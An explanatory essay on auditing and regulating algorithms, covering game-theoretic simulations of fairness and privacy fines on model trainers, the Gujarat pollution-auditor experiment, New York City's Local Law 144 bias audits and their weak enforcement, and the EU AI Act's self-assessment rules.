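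### What the simulations found

Most of the experiments involved guessing gender from photographs, with race as the sensitive feature. Others involved classifying smiles and handwritten digits, and none involved lending. When the regulators announced limits but no fines, the trainer complied at first and then drifted out of compliance, and every game ended with a breach of the fairness or privacy limit.

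When the trainer moved first, its models were on average 5 percentage points more accurate and answered 5 points more of the queries (the models can decline to answer). The fairness gap was also 0.02 larger, and the privacy parameter ε was 4 higher. The change in the gap is small, but adding 4 to ε multiplies the limit on one person's influence by about 55. On these figures, a privacy regulator loses far more than a fairness regulator by waiting to see what trainers release.

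The regulators could enforce their limits without knowing λ₁ and λ₂. In one test they began with C₁ = C₂ = 1, and in many games the trainer broke the fairness limit by about 6 points. Raising both penalties to 3 stopped the fairness violations, but the privacy violations grew and ended only when the regulators raised C₂ to 4.5. A trainer under pressure to meet one limit compensates at the expense of the other, so two agencies that set their fines separately can undermine each other. Very high privacy fines sometimes led to weaker privacy when fairness fines were low.

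### Whether regulators know the curve

All of this depends on the regulators and the trainer sharing one trade-off curve. Suppose a regulator believes that cutting a lender's gap from 20 points to 10 lowers accuracy by 1 point, when it really lowers it by 4. A fine that matters as much to the lender as losing 0.3 points of accuracy per point of gap would seem three times as large as necessary. But removing each point of gap actually lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, so the lender will keep the gap and pay the fine.

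Yaghini and colleagues argue that the parties can use different data as long as the data come from the same population. They tested this by giving the regulators one collection of face photographs and the trainer another. The trainer's model was about 2 per cent more accurate than the regulators', but the game settled in much the same way for both. This was a fairly easy test because both collections were large and labelled for the same task, and each side added its own results to the common curve.

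A lending regulator would be in a weaker position. It rarely has repayment records. The lender does, and a lender that wants a looser limit has a reason to exaggerate the downside of fairness. The curve also moves once applicants respond to the model. The researchers found that different tasks had different curves, so a regulator can't reuse one from another industry. The test with rising fines may be the most useful part of the work for a real regulator, since it requires only an honest measurement of each model and patience in adjusting the fines.

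### Auditors who depend on their clients

An honest measurement usually has to come from an auditor, but in most industries the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. The firm may not rehire an auditor who reports bad news.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a certified auditor every year. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

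The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed with the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

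The researchers also had some plants under the old system re-tested to check how honest the auditors' reports were. Auditors had reported only 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the re-tests found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract least attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

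Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the fund paid them, so the reform probably did not merely attract more honest auditors.

The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this drop came from a few very dirty plants, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, and the reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The deterrence condition explains why, since accurate reports raised the expected penalty a great deal for the dirtiest plants and hardly at all for the others. The regulator threatened closure or disconnected a plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit,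 but under 10 per cent of the time when it was up to one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit, very tentatively, at $7,300. They can't say which of the four changes were responsible, because they introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. They also warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if re-testers began to collude with auditors.

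### From factories to models

Some of this should carry over well to algorithms. The conflict of interest is the same, and repeating an audit may be easier because effluent changes from week to week, while a scoring model should give the same file the same score every time. If the trainer has sealed its model, a second auditor can rerun the first one's cases and expect identical scores.

Even if the two auditors' findings match, the trainer may have sent both the same false answers. Factories can cheat in a similar way by running their filters only on the day of a scheduled visit, and unannounced re-tests are a good remedy for that. For a model, the second auditor would also need the cross-checks described earlier, such as applicants' decision letters.

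Assigning auditors at random is also harder when the work is specialised. An auditor may need months to understand a large lender's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. Finally, the Gujarat regulator already had numerical limits and a record of shutting plants down. I expect the same reform to achieve much less under a law that sets no limit on unfairness, such as New York City's.

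### Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. It covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports impact ratios, the measure used in the four-fifths rule, for sex, race and combinations of the two.

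The duties fall on the employer, which is usually a customer leasing the tool from a trainer outside the city's reach. The employer has a good deal of freedom:

- **Whether the law applies.** It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same model can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.
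- **Who does the audit.** The auditor must have no financial stake in the result, but the employer still selects and pays the auditor.
- **What to do about the result.** The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a terrible ratio and keep using the tool.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

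For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use these tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Of 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

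Employers with poor audit results have a financial reason not to publish them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day, which the paper converts to a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't make clear whether each applicant or job advert counts separately. If publishing a poor impact ratio creates a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million discrimination case, the expected cost is $1 million, so the employer does better to withhold the audit even if the city is certain to impose the maximum fine. Consistent with this, only 9 of 386 published impact ratios were below the four-fifths threshold. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

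### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. In this larger collection, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

The audits often revealed little about the employer that published them. The law lets employers pool their records with those of other firms using the same tool, and readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data was the employer's own. When there are too few real records, auditors may use test data, and at least one used scores from a random-number generator.

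Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 40 of the 100 applicants recorded as women, for a ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the true selection rate for women could be from 27 to 60 per cent, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn and found that 70 per cent of ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28 per cent if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest.

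Three auditing firms produced more than half of the reports. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. Its clients could have influenced the results, or employers could have withheld the audits that their tools failed. Re-tests made it possible to tell these explanations apart in Gujarat, but New York has none.

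### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 review of the law's first two years, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

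The p in the deterrence condition was close to zero. Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The 32 companies had all already published something, and an employer that published nothing faced even less risk of a penalty.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the city's reply. Both work for DCI Consulting, one of the three leading auditing firms, which gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. The city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, more technical help and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources, and it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to *Null Compliance*, the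 law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

The law remains in force, and the department has since become more active in general. In a November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner with more money and staff. Enforcement of the bias audit rules will depend on whether any of those staff look for employers that have published nothing. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

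A version of the law based on the Gujarat experiment would charge employers a fee, have the city assign and pay the auditors, and re-test a random fifth of the tools. It would also need a clear limit on the ratios and a definition of covered tools that doesn't depend on how an employer describes its hiring.

### Who assesses high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act relies even less on outside auditors. Under Article 43, the trainer of a credit-scoring or hiring system checks the system's compliance itself before selling it, through a procedure called internal control. Some biometric systems need approval from an outside assessor (a "notified body"), but the trainer can generally choose which one. Article 27 also requires lenders that use a credit-scoring system to do their own assessment of its effects on people's fundamental rights.

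The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties, among others, to 2 December 2027. National authorities will then be able to investigate a system already in use. The trainer writes the first assessment itself, so a false one will cost it money only if an authority later checks. Whether the deterrence condition holds will therefore depend almost entirely on how often authorities check.
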